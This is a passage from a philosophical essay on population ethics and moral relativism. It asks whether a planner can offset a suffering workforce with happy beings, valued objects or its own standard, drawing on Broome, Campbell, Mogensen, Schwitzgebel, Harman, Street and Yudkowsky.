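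*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, a post on an online forum, describes a smaller case. Humans with a total welfare of +50 share a world with animals whose total is -75, and the humans cannot help these animals. If a population with a negative total can never be better than one with a positive total, the humans seem to have a duty to create happy animals until the sum turns positive. The post's author finds this strange, since the new animals would do nothing for the suffering ones. A total theorist could agree that they wouldn't, but answer that the new animals' lives are good for the new animals themselves. We can accept this and still doubt that it is a reason to create them.

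### Whether a happy life is a reason to create it

Many people think the welfare of happy beings is not a reason to create them. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell, 2026) describes the procreation asymmetry as the view that, all else being equal, it is wrong to create a miserable person but permissible not to create a happy one. If the happy beings' welfare gives the planner no reason to create them, nothing offsets the workers' 300, and the case for the scheme is no better than it was at -250.

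*The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton, 1994), a paper by Broome with a reply by Morton, shows that this thought is surprisingly hard to turn into a consistent ranking of outcomes. Broome starts with a couple who stay childless because they think their own lives will go slightly better that way. Most people would say that the good life their child would have had gave the couple no reason to have her, not that it gave them a reason which their own interests outweighed. Broome calls this the basic intuition, that a person's existence is ethically neutral if her life would be good.

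A natural way to express the intuition is to compare two outcomes only by how good they are for the people who exist in both. Suppose the planner can create a happy being with welfare +3, create her with welfare +4, or not create her, and nobody else is affected. By this principle, not creating her is exactly as good as creating her at +3 and exactly as good as creating her at +4. But she exists in both of the outcomes where she is created, and +4 is better for her, so the principle also ranks +4 above +3. Two outcomes that are each exactly as good as a third can't differ in value, so the principle contradicts itself.

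Another of Broome's examples is worse. Parents have one child and are considering a second.

| Option | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not created |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is better than A, because only the first child exists in both and she prefers 6 to 5. C is plausibly better than B, because it contains more welfare, shared equally. But A is better than C, because the first child is again the only one who exists in both and she prefers A. So whichever option the parents choose, another is better.

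The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested that "better than" may really form circles like this, because different considerations can matter in different comparisons. Broome replies that goodness is a property and the comparative of any property must be transitive. He also considers the idea that welfare is a conditional good, which matters only if the person exists. This sounds right for the couple, who are free to have a child or not, and should give any child they have as good a life as they can. But it produces the same circle in the case of the parents of two, so Broome abandons it.

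Morton answers that the contradiction disappears if some outcomes are incomparable. A world with the happy being need not be better than, worse than or exactly as good as a world without her, even though +4 is better than +3 if she exists. But this may help the planner. If adding happy beings left the world exactly as good as before, the workforce would be just as bad with them as without them, but this doesn't follow if the two worlds are only incomparable. Someone may find that neither music nor law would be the better career, and a slightly lower salary in law need not make music better. Likewise, a world with the workforce and the happy beings might be incomparable with a world that has neither, even though the workforce alone makes things worse by 250. The planner couldn't say that it had improved the world, but it could deny having made it worse. To prevent this, a defender of neutrality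 would have to limit how large a loss the planner could deny in this way.

### Theories on which only harm makes an act wrong

The asymmetry may be easier to defend as a claim about what we may do than as a ranking of outcomes. Campbell describes a family of harm-avoidance theories that explain the asymmetry by saying that nobody is harmed when a happy person is never created. On all of these theories, an act is permissible if it results in no harm, provided that only the number, identities and welfare of people are at stake. Campbell sets aside choices between different happy people, where some of these theorists think an act can be wrong without harming anyone. Besides comparative harm, these theorists recognise existential harm, which someone suffers if her life is bad and she would not exist under the other option.

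The simplest theory of this kind requires the planner to minimise total harm. Creating nobody results in a harm of 50, since the ten beneficiaries go without their +5. Creating the workforce results in a harm of 300, and the happy beings do not reduce it. They even add to it if the planner could have made them at +4 instead of +3, because each of them then suffers a comparative harm of 1, and the total rises to 400.

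This last feature creates a problem for the theory. In a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross, you can let Anne live alone at 1, let Anne and Bob both live at 10, or put Anne at -2,000 and Bob at 1,000. The harms are 9, 990 and 2,010 respectively, so the theory requires you to leave Anne alone at 1. But letting both live at 10 is far better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. It counts as harmful only because Bob would have had 1,000 in the option where Anne is tortured.

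Michael McDermott and Joe Horton have each proposed a more careful theory, in which an act is permissible if nobody can reasonably object to it. For McDermott, Bob can reasonably object to living at 10 only if some alternative would be better for him and result in less total harm. No alternative would do both, so creating him is allowed. Horton's test compares sums of welfare and also requires that nobody can reasonably object to the alternative. It makes the option with Anne and Bob at 10 compulsory, which seems right.

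Campbell shows that both theories go wrong in a different case:

| Option | Ella | Each of n other people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -9 | not created |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | -10 | 1,000 |

If n is 1, both theories permit option 1, in which the only person who exists has a bad life, although everyone could have had a good one. Campbell then proves that the problem is general. When n is very large, a harm-avoidance theorist can't accept all of the following claims:

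- If only options 1 and 3 are available, option 1 harms nobody, so it is permissible and option 3 is not required.
- Making option 2 available as well can't make option 3 required, because Ella is the only person harmed by option 1, and option 3 is even worse for her.
- Option 1 is wrong when option 2 is available, because it gives everyone who exists a bad life when all could have had good ones.
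- Option 2 is wrong if it leaves enough people far enough below the welfare they could have had.
- At least one option is permissible.

Campbell's wording lets the limit in the fourth claim vary with the set of options, so a defender could avoid the contradiction by always setting the limit higher than the number of people involved. Fixing the limit in advance repairs the proof.

Campbell thinks the least objectionable solution is to drop the limit, perhaps by giving people who exist anyway absolute priority over happy people whose existence depends on the choice. But if Josie could live alone at a welfare level of 100, at 101 alongside many people at 1, or at 99 alongside the same people at 99, absolute priority would require the second option. Josie would be two points better off than in the third, but everyone else would have a life barely worth living instead of a very good one.

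Campbell thinks the result casts doubt on the asymmetry itself. If so, the planner may have some reason to create happy beings. But the planner would still have to show that this reason is strong enough to justify creating 100 miserable ones, which is a much stronger claim.

Some harm-avoidance theorists already allow part of this balancing. In an earlier paper also titled *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024) note that on some of these theories, creating good lives can justify harm but is never required. This would explain why people may continue the human race although some of their descendants will have bad lives, and why parents may give up some of their own welfare to have a happy child. A planner could claim the same permission for its 100 happy beings. The comparison with continuing the human race is weakest if the planner could have created the happy beings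 without the workers. Even if it couldn't, it still chose to build a scheme in which 100 identifiable roles come with a life at -3, while parents don't know that their child will be one of the unlucky ones and usually try to prevent it.

### Suffering that no number of happy lives can outweigh

Another response is to let happy lives count but deny that they can outweigh the worst suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives this conclusion from two premises that many people would find plausible:

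- However many good lives we add to the world, and however good they are, adding enough bad lives alongside them makes things worse overall. This is so even if the bad lives are only just not worth living.
- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.

Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that unaffected people make no difference to it. Given these assumptions, even one tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, 1,000 mildly bad lives, then ten tortured lives would be no worse than 10,000 mildly bad ones, and so on up to the number of tortured lives in the second premise, contradicting that premise. By the first premise, some number of mildly bad lives outweighs any given population of happy lives. One tortured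 life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives together, so no number of happy lives can make up for one tortured life.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and it might not protect the workers. If -3 is a bad life but well short of a tortured one, the 100 happy beings could still offset the workforce. A planner could then create any number of workers with lives just above the threshold, as long as it also created enough happy beings.

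The main problem with accepting the conclusion is that it would then seem better if nobody were ever born again. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, and at least one of them will almost certainly have a tortured life. He offers two ways to soften this implication. First, the threshold might be so low that we can't be confident anyone will ever fall below it. Second, a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what we should do, since we may have other reasons to preserve humanity.

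Giving up one of the assumptions doesn't help much. If we can't rank every pair of populations, we still get the weaker result that some number of tortured lives is too large for any number of happy lives to make up for. Even if that number were ten billion, it would be tiny compared with 10²⁸. If unaffected people can change the ranking, whether the planner should create its workforce might depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which is an old objection of Parfit's to such theories.

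Anyone who gives up the second premise will probably have to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that ten billion lives of unbroken agony are better than a vast number of lives almost worth living. Giving up the first premise means accepting that some lives are so good that they can justify any number of mildly bad ones. One theory of this kind, lexical total utilitarianism, gives each life one score for deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for lesser goods and bads. We add up each kind of score separately, and in the simplest version lesser goods and bads matter only when the totals for deep goods are tied.

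Suppose each of 100 workers scores (0, -3), because their lives are only mildly bad, and the ten beneficiaries together score (0, 50). If the planner adds one sublime being at (1, 0), the total is (1, -250). With a million workers, it would be (1, -2,999,950). Both totals rank above (0, 0), so one sublime being could justify a workforce of any size. The theory avoids both repugnant conclusions, but it gives very little protection to people whose lives are bad without being terrible.

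People who think that some suffering can't be outweighed often appeal to cases like Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". In the story, a whole city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and some citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with them because using the child in this way is wrong, not because no amount of happiness could outweigh her suffering. He doesn't have the same reaction to a version in which the child lives in a distant country and the city would have to sacrifice its happiness to save her, though the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld does. If Mogensen is right, these cases count against the workforce because the planner uses the workers for other people's benefit, and adding happy beings would not change that.

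In another argument, you imagine living through every life in an outcome, one after another, and consider whether you would accept 70 years of the worst possible torture for any amount of bliss afterwards. Some people are sure they would refuse, and conclude that no happiness could make up for such suffering. Others would accept. This thought experiment favors the planner because it assumes that whoever suffers the torture also enjoys the bliss, whereas the workers who suffer and the beings who are happy are different individuals.

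#### The cost of avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion

The minimalist theories described earlier avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion because, on these views, the 100 happy beings add no value. In 2018, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argued that every plausible theory leads either to the Very Repugnant Conclusion or to something equally repugnant. In their extended version, a very large population exists in either case, and giving each member a tiny benefit can justify adding any number of terrible lives.

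A minimalist who adds up suffering faces a version of this problem too. Suppose 300,001 people are in pain, and the workforce would relieve each of them by 0.001. The total relief is 300.001, slightly more than the workers' total suffering of 300, so on this count creating the workers is an improvement. Minimalists reply that relieving pain is a less frivolous aim than adding pleasure to lives that are already good. The aims do differ, but each worker still lives at -3 to give other people relief they would barely notice.

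Some minimalists avoid this by holding that no number of mild pains is as bad as one unbearable pain. They must then accept any number of people in barely bearable pain if this prevents one case of unbearable pain. All minimalists must also accept that an empty world is at least as good as any populated one, however happy its people are. They see no loss in an empty world, because nobody is there to miss anything. Many other people will find this as hard to believe as the conclusion that minimalism helps to avoid.

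### Paying the workers themselves

So far, the planner has done nothing for the workers, but it could instead offset their pain by giving them pleasure. If it builds pleasures worth 4 into each worker's life, each worker ends up at +1, though still in daily pain. The account then comes to 50 + 100 = +150 without any additional beings. Rawls's complaint about compensating one person for another's loss no longer applies.

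Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Hedonic Offsetting for Harms to Artificial Intelligence?*, considers this idea for conscious AI systems with minds like ours. On the simple version, the makers of such a system meet all their obligations to it if the pleasure they give it at least equals the harm they inflict. Schwitzgebel rejects this because we don't accept such offsetting between people. I can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that I once supported her pay rise, even if the rise did her more good than the punch did harm.

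Offsetting looks even worse when the planner created the being who is harmed. Schwitzgebel imagines a couple, Ana and Vijay, who give their child eight very happy years, then hand him over to a sadist or have him painlessly killed so that they can afford a boat. The happy years may well outweigh the harm, but they don't justify it. Parents owe a child continuing care, and Schwitzgebel argues that the makers of a humanlike AI would owe it the same.

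The package version allows the offset only if the benefit and the harm are inseparable. For example, you do nothing wrong if you crack someone's ribs while giving the CPR that saves their life. Some people defend humane farming similarly, arguing that the pig has a good life until slaughter and that the farmer would never have bred it without the prospect of selling the meat. Schwitzgebel doubts that the good life and the slaughter are inseparable, because the farmer could still spare the pig. Even if the defense works for pigs, the same argument wouldn't justify Ana and Vijay killing their son at eight, or an owner deleting a happy AI to save $15 a month.

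These replies work because the creator could still hold back the harm. Neither the planner's wish to hurt the workers nor its refusal to dig wells without a workforce makes the harm unavoidable. The replies are less decisive if such a worker could not exist without the pain. This is the non-identity problem again, and Harman would still ask whether the planner could have created different workers without the pain.

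Schwitzgebel does accept a modest version, in which enough pleasure can sometimes prevent a harm from being a wrong. If you have just done your neighbours a huge favour, they may have no grounds for complaint when your party runs until 10:30 instead of 10:00. Similarly, an AI whose normal state is intense joy might owe its makers a moderately unpleasant task. Schwitzgebel wants us to be cautious about such demands. One reader commented under the post that building pleasure into an AI's code would take its makers almost no effort, so leaving it out would be cartoonishly cruel. If the makers already owed the AI that pleasure, they can't also count it as compensation for an unpleasant task, which is another reason for caution.

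Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a case in which such an offset would have to make up for a great deal of harm. An imaginary company builds Emma, a working computer model of a human brain, and tests and adjusts her until her goals suit the company. The process takes billions of years of her subjective time and includes fear, bereavement and painful stimuli. The company also deletes many copies of her along the way. Bradley and Saad allow that causing suffering isn't always wrong, since a runner's pain may make an achievement greater and a painful medical treatment may prevent something worse. But nearly all of Emma's suffering is avoidable, and very little of it is for her benefit.

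Those two conditions count against an offset even if pleasure brings Emma's total above zero, because pleasure that the company adds separately doesn't make the pain any less avoidable or mean that it was for her sake. Bradley and Saad also argue that the company wronged Emma by creating her when it could foresee all this and planned neither to love her nor to promote her happiness for her own sake.

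Bradley and Saad argue that Emma would still be exploited if the company designed her to enjoy working for nothing. She never freely agreed to the work, and her makers shaped her attitudes through suffering, deception and constant surveillance. A welfare total that counted only her pleasure and pain could be high and still leave out these complaints. The same would be true of workers who scored +1 because the planner had designed them to enjoy their treatment.

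### Adding things that only the planner values

The 300,000 things in the second variant might be patterns, sculptures or simple organisms that feel nothing. They gain nothing from existing, so the 300 points come entirely from the planner's standard. If each of them instead had a life that was good for it by 0.001, this would be a version of the first variant with less good in each life, and a total theorist would have to accept the offset.

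A commenter on *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* notes that tiny values can add up quickly. If a one-gram paperclip is worth 1 unit, a tonne of paperclips is worth a million. Someone who valued a one-tonne sculpture at a billion would still make the sculpture first, because the same steel produces a thousand times more value that way. Limited resources can therefore restrain a planner that values many things, but they don't restrain its choice of values. It could reach a total of 300 by valuing 300,000 things at 0.001 each, 300 things at 1 each, or a single thing at 300.

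If the planner could make the things without the workforce, the second variant wouldn't be its best option even by its own standard, because the things alone are worth +300 and adding the workforce reduces this to +50. The planner's case is strongest if the things can't be made without the workers. The workers then suffer 300 points of harm to produce something that benefits nobody except the ten people who gain 50 between them.

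The workers lose 300 and the planner's standard values the things at 300, so the planner's total has no net loss, even without the beneficiaries' gain. But this doesn't show that anyone else has a reason to accept that total. To conclude that the harm has been offset, the planner must also assume that its valuation has authority over others, so that the value it assigns to a thing can count against harm to beings who don't value it at all.

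The first variant didn't need this premise. People who reject it may deny that the happy beings' welfare justifies creating them or can make up for what happens to the workers. But they can agree, without sharing any special enthusiasm the planner has, that those lives are good for the beings who live them.

The planner could try to do without the premise by counting its own satisfaction. If it has welfare and enjoys having the things, everyone's account should include that enjoyment, but only as one being's pleasure, measured on the same scale as the workers' pain. A collector who gains 5 points of welfare from a roomful of objects adds 5 to the total, however highly he values them. On a theory that measures welfare by feelings, a planner that feels nothing adds nothing. A desire theorist might say that the planner's life goes better because it gets what it wants, but would still have to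 compare that gain with the workers' losses and could not simply adopt the planner's own figure of 300.

The planner could also claim that the things really are valuable, as many people think a great painting would be even if nobody ever saw it again. Others can dispute this claim, and the planner could be mistaken, so its own valuation would be evidence at most. It would still have to explain why the things are valuable enough to offset the suffering involved in producing them.

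If a planner's valuation counted simply because the planner held it, other agents could claim the same authority for theirs. Suppose a critic thinks that each thing makes the world worse by 0.001. The critic would then score the second variant at 50 - 300 - 300 = -550, while the planner scores it at +50. Both use the same method, and it gives no reason to prefer the planner's total.

In the economist Partha Dasgupta's theory, whether one outcome is better than another depends on the population. Each population gives more weight to its own members than to outsiders, who include people who don't yet exist. Broome objects that the theory treats new lives as neutral only if outsiders get no weight at all, which no community could justify. The theory also doesn't cover objects that have no welfare, so the planner would need to extend it before using it here.

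Broome raises another problem for the theory that also applies to the planner. Suppose the parents in the earlier example have decided to have a second child, and must choose in advance between a welfare of 6 for the first child and 1 for the second, or 4 for each. If the second child counts for little because she doesn't exist yet, 6 and 1 comes out better. But Broome thinks the parents plausibly ought to choose 4 each, because that is better from the point of view of the family that will then exist. By the same reasoning, a planner that has decided to create something should consider its plan from the point of view of the population it will bring about. That population will include the 100 workers, while the 300,000 things will have no point of view from which the plan could be better.

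## Whether the planner's own standard settles what is harmful

By now the planner has chosen which beings count, how much good makes up for a harm, and what its 300,000 things are worth. It could defend all of these choices at once by adopting relativism. If no weights are correct apart from somebody's standard, a critic who puts the workforce at -250 has found no mistake and has only used a different standard. One of the best-known arguments a planner could cite comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. He published it in 1975 as "Moral Relativism Defended", and it later appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). (The Harman who wrote about harm in creation is Elizabeth Harman.)

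### Gilbert Harman's argument from reasons

Harman compares moral judgements with judgements of size. A dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. Likewise, he argues, it can be wrong relative to one agreement, but not another, for someone to do something. A group has an agreement in this sense if each member intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend the same, even without a contract or ceremony.

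He restricts the claim to what he calls inner judgements, which are that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. It doesn't cover judgements that a person is evil, an institution is unjust or something terrible has happened. He also leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth with no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would injure us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, or that attacking us would be wrong of them, though we would fight back and judge them to be terrible enemies. He says much the same of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, whom the firm has raised from childhood to respect its own "family" and despise everyone else. This man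 has been sent to kill a bank manager, and he would laugh if we told him that he ought not to do it. We can call him a criminal and send the police, but saying that he "ought" not to kill would imply that our moral concerns carry some weight with him.

It also sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. Harman uses Stalin, another mass murderer, to argue that the enormity of the crime doesn't explain this. If we imagine a Stalin who dreaded the killing but went ahead because he thought the alternative was even worse, it no longer sounds odd to say that he ought not to have done it. Harman concludes that the oddness in Hitler's case comes from his being beyond the reach of the considerations we would appeal to. In a later discussion, Harman turns the invaders into Martians whom our weapons can't hurt, and uses the case to test whether people are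 intuitively relativists. This version is cleaner because nobody can take our condemnation as a threat.

The reasoning behind these examples has four steps:

- If someone morally ought to do something, they have a reason to do it.
- They have such a reason only if sound reasoning could lead them to act on it, given their aims, desires and intentions.
- Reasoning well doesn't by itself give everyone the same aims.
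- So there can be agents who reason perfectly well and have no reason to spare us, and the moral "ought" doesn't apply to them.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) stated more exactly that a moral demand applies to a person only if they accept it, or would accept it if not for ignorance of the facts, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as confusion or mental illness. He thinks some professional criminals have none of these failings and still reject the demand not to kill.

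Kantians deny the third step because they think reason itself can be a source of motives, and in 1975 Harman simply assumed that they were wrong. Others reject the second step by distinguishing reasons that justify an act from reasons that could move a person to do it. On that distinction, someone unmoved by his victims might still have a justifying reason to spare them. Harman replies that nobody has given evidence that "reason" has two meanings. That puts the burden of proof on his opponents, but it doesn't show that a reason must be able to move the person who has it.

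Even if every step of the argument is sound, it doesn't show that the workforce is harmless. Suppose the planner is as indifferent to its workers as the beings from space are to us. On Harman's view, the critic then can't say that it is wrong of the planner to create them. She can still say that the workers' condition is terrible and the institution unjust, and she can treat the planner as an enemy. The claim that each worker suffers a harm of 3 can also still be true, because it isn't about what the planner ought to do and so doesn't depend on what could motivate the planner.

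Harman also offers evidence that morality rests on agreement. Most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help, which is why they think a doctor may not cut up one patient to save five others with that patient's organs. Everyone gains if nobody harms anyone, but the rich and strong would gain little from a strong duty to help, since they would do most of the helping. A compromise between them and the poor and weak would therefore contain a strict rule against harm and a milder duty to help, which is roughly what most people believe.

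This explanation is ingenious, but it offers little to beings without bargaining power. Harman accepts that our concern for animals can't come from an agreement with them. He traces it to coherence, because a plan to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals looks arbitrary. But coherence competes with habit and desire, and he thinks this is why our attitudes to animals are weak and wavering. Slaves can organise and threaten revolt, which gives their owners another reason to include them in the agreement. If a planner designed its workers to be docile, they would be in the same position as animals. It seems hard to deny that a docile worker has as strong a claim as a rebellious one. If so, the claim can't come entirely from bargaining power.

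### Coherent agents with abhorrent values

The philosopher Sharon Street ties reasons to individuals rather than to groups. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) explains that, on her theory, things are valuable because we value them. A fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements. Street imagines two simple organisms, one that values only survival and one that values only its own death. If both find a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone and the second to eat it. Neither is mistaken about what it values, because neither has any other value by which to criticise it.

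The standard test of this theory is an ideally coherent Caligula, who enjoys torturing people, knows all the facts and has no value that conflicts with his enjoyment. Street accepts that such a person is possible and would have conclusive reason to torture. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think that anyone who reasons about what to do is thereby committed to some moral principles, so Caligula must have made a mistake in his reasoning. Street doubts that reasoning alone can establish moral principles, and her doubt is reasonable, since nobody has derived them in a way that most philosophers accept.

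A planner with perfectly coherent values that gave the workers no weight would be in Caligula's position, and on Street's theory it might have no reason to spare them. But the workers hate the pain, so on the same theory they have reason to stop the planner, and neither side's values have more authority than the other's. Greif argues that the theory is really a form of relativism about individuals. If he is right, a planner that appeals to the theory has to say which individual's values decide whether creating the workers is wrong.

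### Whose standard applies

In a 1976 paper, the philosopher David Lyons distinguished two answers to that question. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* (2009) set them out in terms of groups:

- Agent relativism: what makes an act right is that it fits the norms of the group to which the person acting belongs, and no other norms matter.
- Appraiser relativism: what makes a moral judgement valid is that it fits the norms of the group to which the person judging belongs, and no other norms matter.

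Philosophers sometimes call the individual version subjectivism. To apply both versions to the workforce, suppose each party judges by its own moral account and calls an act permissible if the total is positive.

| Who judges | Weight on each worker | Own total | "It is permissible": agent relativism | "It is permissible": appraiser relativism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner | 0 | +50 | True | True |
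| A rival planner | 0.1 | +20 | True | True |
| A worker | 1 | -250 | True | False |
| An outside critic | 1 | -250 | True | False |

The planner wants to argue that moral verdicts are relative to a standard, that its own standard permits the workforce, and that the workforce is therefore permissible. Under appraiser relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) entry describes as the more common position, that conclusion is true only when the planner, or someone with similar values, states it. A worker who says that the workforce is wrong speaks just as truly. The planner can't correct her by citing its own standard, because that standard doesn't determine whether her judgement is true.

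Only agent relativism makes the planner's verdict on its own conduct hold for everyone, including its victims, but it also protects their resistance from the planner's criticism. Suppose the workers sabotage their machines, and their own norms permit this. They are now the agents, so the sabotage is right, and the planner would be saying something false if it condemned them.

The definition also refers to the agent's group, so a planner in a society that forbids such workforces cannot rely on its own private values. If the workers belong to the same group, their values may help shape its norms. Lyons also notes that someone may belong to several groups with conflicting norms, in which case agent relativism might imply that the same act is both right and wrong. A planner could avoid these difficulties by claiming to be a group of one, but it would need a reason other than convenience for drawing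 the boundary there.

Harman's theory doesn't fill this gap for the planner, because it combines both kinds of relativism. An inner judgement requires both the speaker and the person she judges to be parties to the agreement. If they aren't, the inner judgement is out of place, but it doesn't follow that the person acted rightly. Harman also considers moralities with one member, such as that of a pacifist who thinks it would be wrong for him to take part in killing but won't say it is wrong of others. Harman thinks a person can use such a morality to make inner judgements only about themselves. A planner with a standard nobody shares therefore couldn't use it to tell the workers they ought to work, or the critic she ought to keep quiet.

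Relativism alone doesn't imply that anyone should tolerate the planner, since "people ought to be tolerant" would be true relative to some standards and false relative to others. The philosopher David Wong adds a principle that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. This would give critics some reason not to interfere if no facts or logic could persuade the planner. But the planner interferes with its workers all day, so it would have to be able to justify this to them too, and gains to ten other people seem unlikely to persuade them.

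### Whether the planner could ever be wrong

Relativists argue that a planner can make moral mistakes even if its own standard determines what is right for it, because people often misunderstand what their own standards imply. Harman describes a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery. The society's other principles count against slavery once the facts are known, but a myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. So even relative to the existing agreement, the owners ought to free their slaves.

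He then imagines a second society whose agreement contains nothing against slavery. We can call that society unjust, but it would be out of place to say that it was wrong of its members to own slaves. Harman thinks such a society is unlikely, because treating people differently according to their birth is arbitrary, and coherence always counts against that to some degree. A planner that minds pain in its ten beneficiaries but ignores the same pain in its workers faces the same pressure, unless it has a principled reason for the difference. But if its desire to keep the workforce is stronger than its desire for coherence, Harman's theory doesn't require it to change.

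Street allows for two kinds of mistake. Someone may be wrong about the facts, as the organism that values survival would be if it took the poisonous plant for food. Someone may also hold a value that fails when judged by their other values. Greif doubts that Street's theory can identify mistakes of the second kind. Suppose Joe values both his long-term health and smoking. Whichever value he starts from, he has to give up the other. Street says that he should start with the value he holds more strongly, because it is more truly his. Greif answers that Street's theory permits only rules that are part of what it is to value anything, and this rule is not, because someone who started from the weaker value would still be valuing, though perhaps badly.

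Suppose the planner believes both that pain is bad wherever it occurs and that its workers don't count. For relativists, which belief is mistaken depends on which is stronger. If the belief about pain is stronger, the planner is wrong to exclude the workers. If the exclusion is stronger, the planner should instead give up its concern about pain, which may make things worse for the workers. Relativists can therefore explain how a planner might be wrong, but they have to accept that a planner with no conflicting values and no false beliefs is making no mistake.

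The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes come to think their own moral values were mistaken, which suggests they don't believe that holding a value makes it correct. It also describes a related problem about moral progress. If slavery was permissible by the standards of Americans before the Civil War and impermissible by their standards afterwards, a relativist seems able to say that the standards changed but not that they improved. The usual reply is that abolitionists appealed to values Americans already held. This fits the history of abolition fairly well, but it doesn't help the workers if the planner has no values they could appeal to.

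### Whether any disagreement is left

When the planner calls the workforce permissible and the critic calls it wrong, they seem to contradict each other. But if each speaks only of their own standard, they disagree no more than two people in different cities do when one says that the sun is shining and the other says that it isn't. The philosopher Charles Stevenson objected that understanding moral claims this way turns real moral disputes into misunderstandings.

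One reply is that the two still disagree in their attitudes, since the planner favours the workforce and the critic opposes it. Lyons answers that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs. If the critic believes only that the workforce violates her group's principles, and the planner believes only that it doesn't violate its own, it isn't clear how these compatible beliefs could support conflicting attitudes. But attitudes don't always need such support. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give the example of taste, where people don't usually stop disliking peanut butter when they realise that their dislike is a fact about them. The notes add that morality may be different, because people might lose their moral attitudes if they came to see them as reports about a group's norms.

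Harman replies that relativists who argue about cruelty to animals assume they share a morality and are disputing what it implies. If they discover they don't share one, they have been talking past each other and should stop arguing in those terms. For people who aren't relativists, he uses an analogy from physics. Newtonian physicists thought an object's mass was the same in every frame of reference, while in relativity theory it depends on the frame. We still count a Newtonian's measurement as right if it is correct for the frame she was in. Likewise, Harman counts a moral judgement by someone who believes in absolute values as right if it is correct relative to the morality that person accepts. Two absolutists can then really contradict each other and both be right in this sense.

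Ordinary usage may also be less uniform than Stevenson assumes in his objection. In studies discussed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers describe a moral dispute and ask whether at most one side can be correct. Participants are more likely to say yes when the two sides belong to the same culture than when they come from very different ones. These answers count against treating relativism as an obvious misuse of moral language, though they don't show whether it is true.

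If the objection succeeds, it is a problem for appraiser relativism, but it doesn't help the planner. The planner wants the workforce to continue and the critic wants it to stop, and they can't both get what they want, even if their claims are compatible. A relativist critic who fully understands the theory has as much reason to shut the workforce down as she had before.

#### Whether an alien standard is about right and wrong at all

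Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, accepts that very different minds may not disagree about morality, and uses this against relativism. He imagines Pebblesorters, creatures who care only about arranging pebbles in heaps of prime-numbered size. They would split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and they find this as important as we find saving lives. Yudkowsky calls such an act "p-right", meaning that it satisfies the Pebblesorters' standard, and says this is a different property from being right. Humans and Pebblesorters could agree on which acts are right and which are p-right. He holds that humans do what is right because it is right, not because the standard is human.

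In another of his examples, five people find a pie in the woods and one of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it. Yudkowsky argues that the others don't have to weigh his claim against theirs as one more opinion about fairness. "Fair" means something more definite than "whatever everyone can be persuaded to call fair", and it doesn't mean Dennis getting everything. The same would apply to a planner that calls its plan harmless to the workforce. If the planner means only that the workforce loses nothing the planner cares about, it has described its own values without answering the critic, who asked what happens to the workers.

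One reader objected that this was still relativism, or even nihilism. He thought morality was supposed to decide between groups with different interests, but if humans do what is right and Pebblesorters do what is p-right, nothing decides between them and the better-armed side will win. Another reader pointed out that the argument still works if the two species trade places. A Pebblesorter could say that saving lives is merely "h-right", which doesn't interest anyone who cares about what really matters.

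Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry and denies that it matters. He seems right that our concern for suffering isn't arbitrary just because another creature could make a parallel speech. But his argument can't persuade a Pebblesorter, and he doesn't expect it to. A greater difficulty is deciding when two parties mean the same thing by "right". If deep differences in values give the word a new meaning, a slaveholder and an abolitionist might be answering different questions, but most of us think the slaveholder got the same question wrong. The argument works best against a planner whose values are so alien that it shares no moral vocabulary with us. A human planner who claims the workforce is harmless usually expects other people to understand "harmless" in its normal sense.

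### Whether the planner can rewrite its standard

Suppose a planner counts its workers fully and its account totals -250. It then changes its own values to give the workers a weight of zero, and the total becomes +50. If a planner's own standard settles what is harmful, this planner seems to have made its plan harmless by editing itself. It could do the same for almost any plan, as with the free choice of weights described earlier.

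Relativists don't have to approve of the planner changing its values. Changing them is itself an act, and the planner chooses it while it still has the old values. By those values, it ought not to make the change, because the foreseeable result is a workforce with a total of -250. Afterwards, the planner would approve of both the workforce and the change by its new values. But it can't use that later approval as a reason to make the change, because it doesn't yet hold the new values when it decides.

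This reply protects the workers only before the edit. Once the planner has changed, a theory that judges each agent by its present values gives no basis for calling the later planner worse than the earlier one. Greif makes a similar objection to Street's theory, which he thinks doesn't allow people to evaluate their distant past and future selves.

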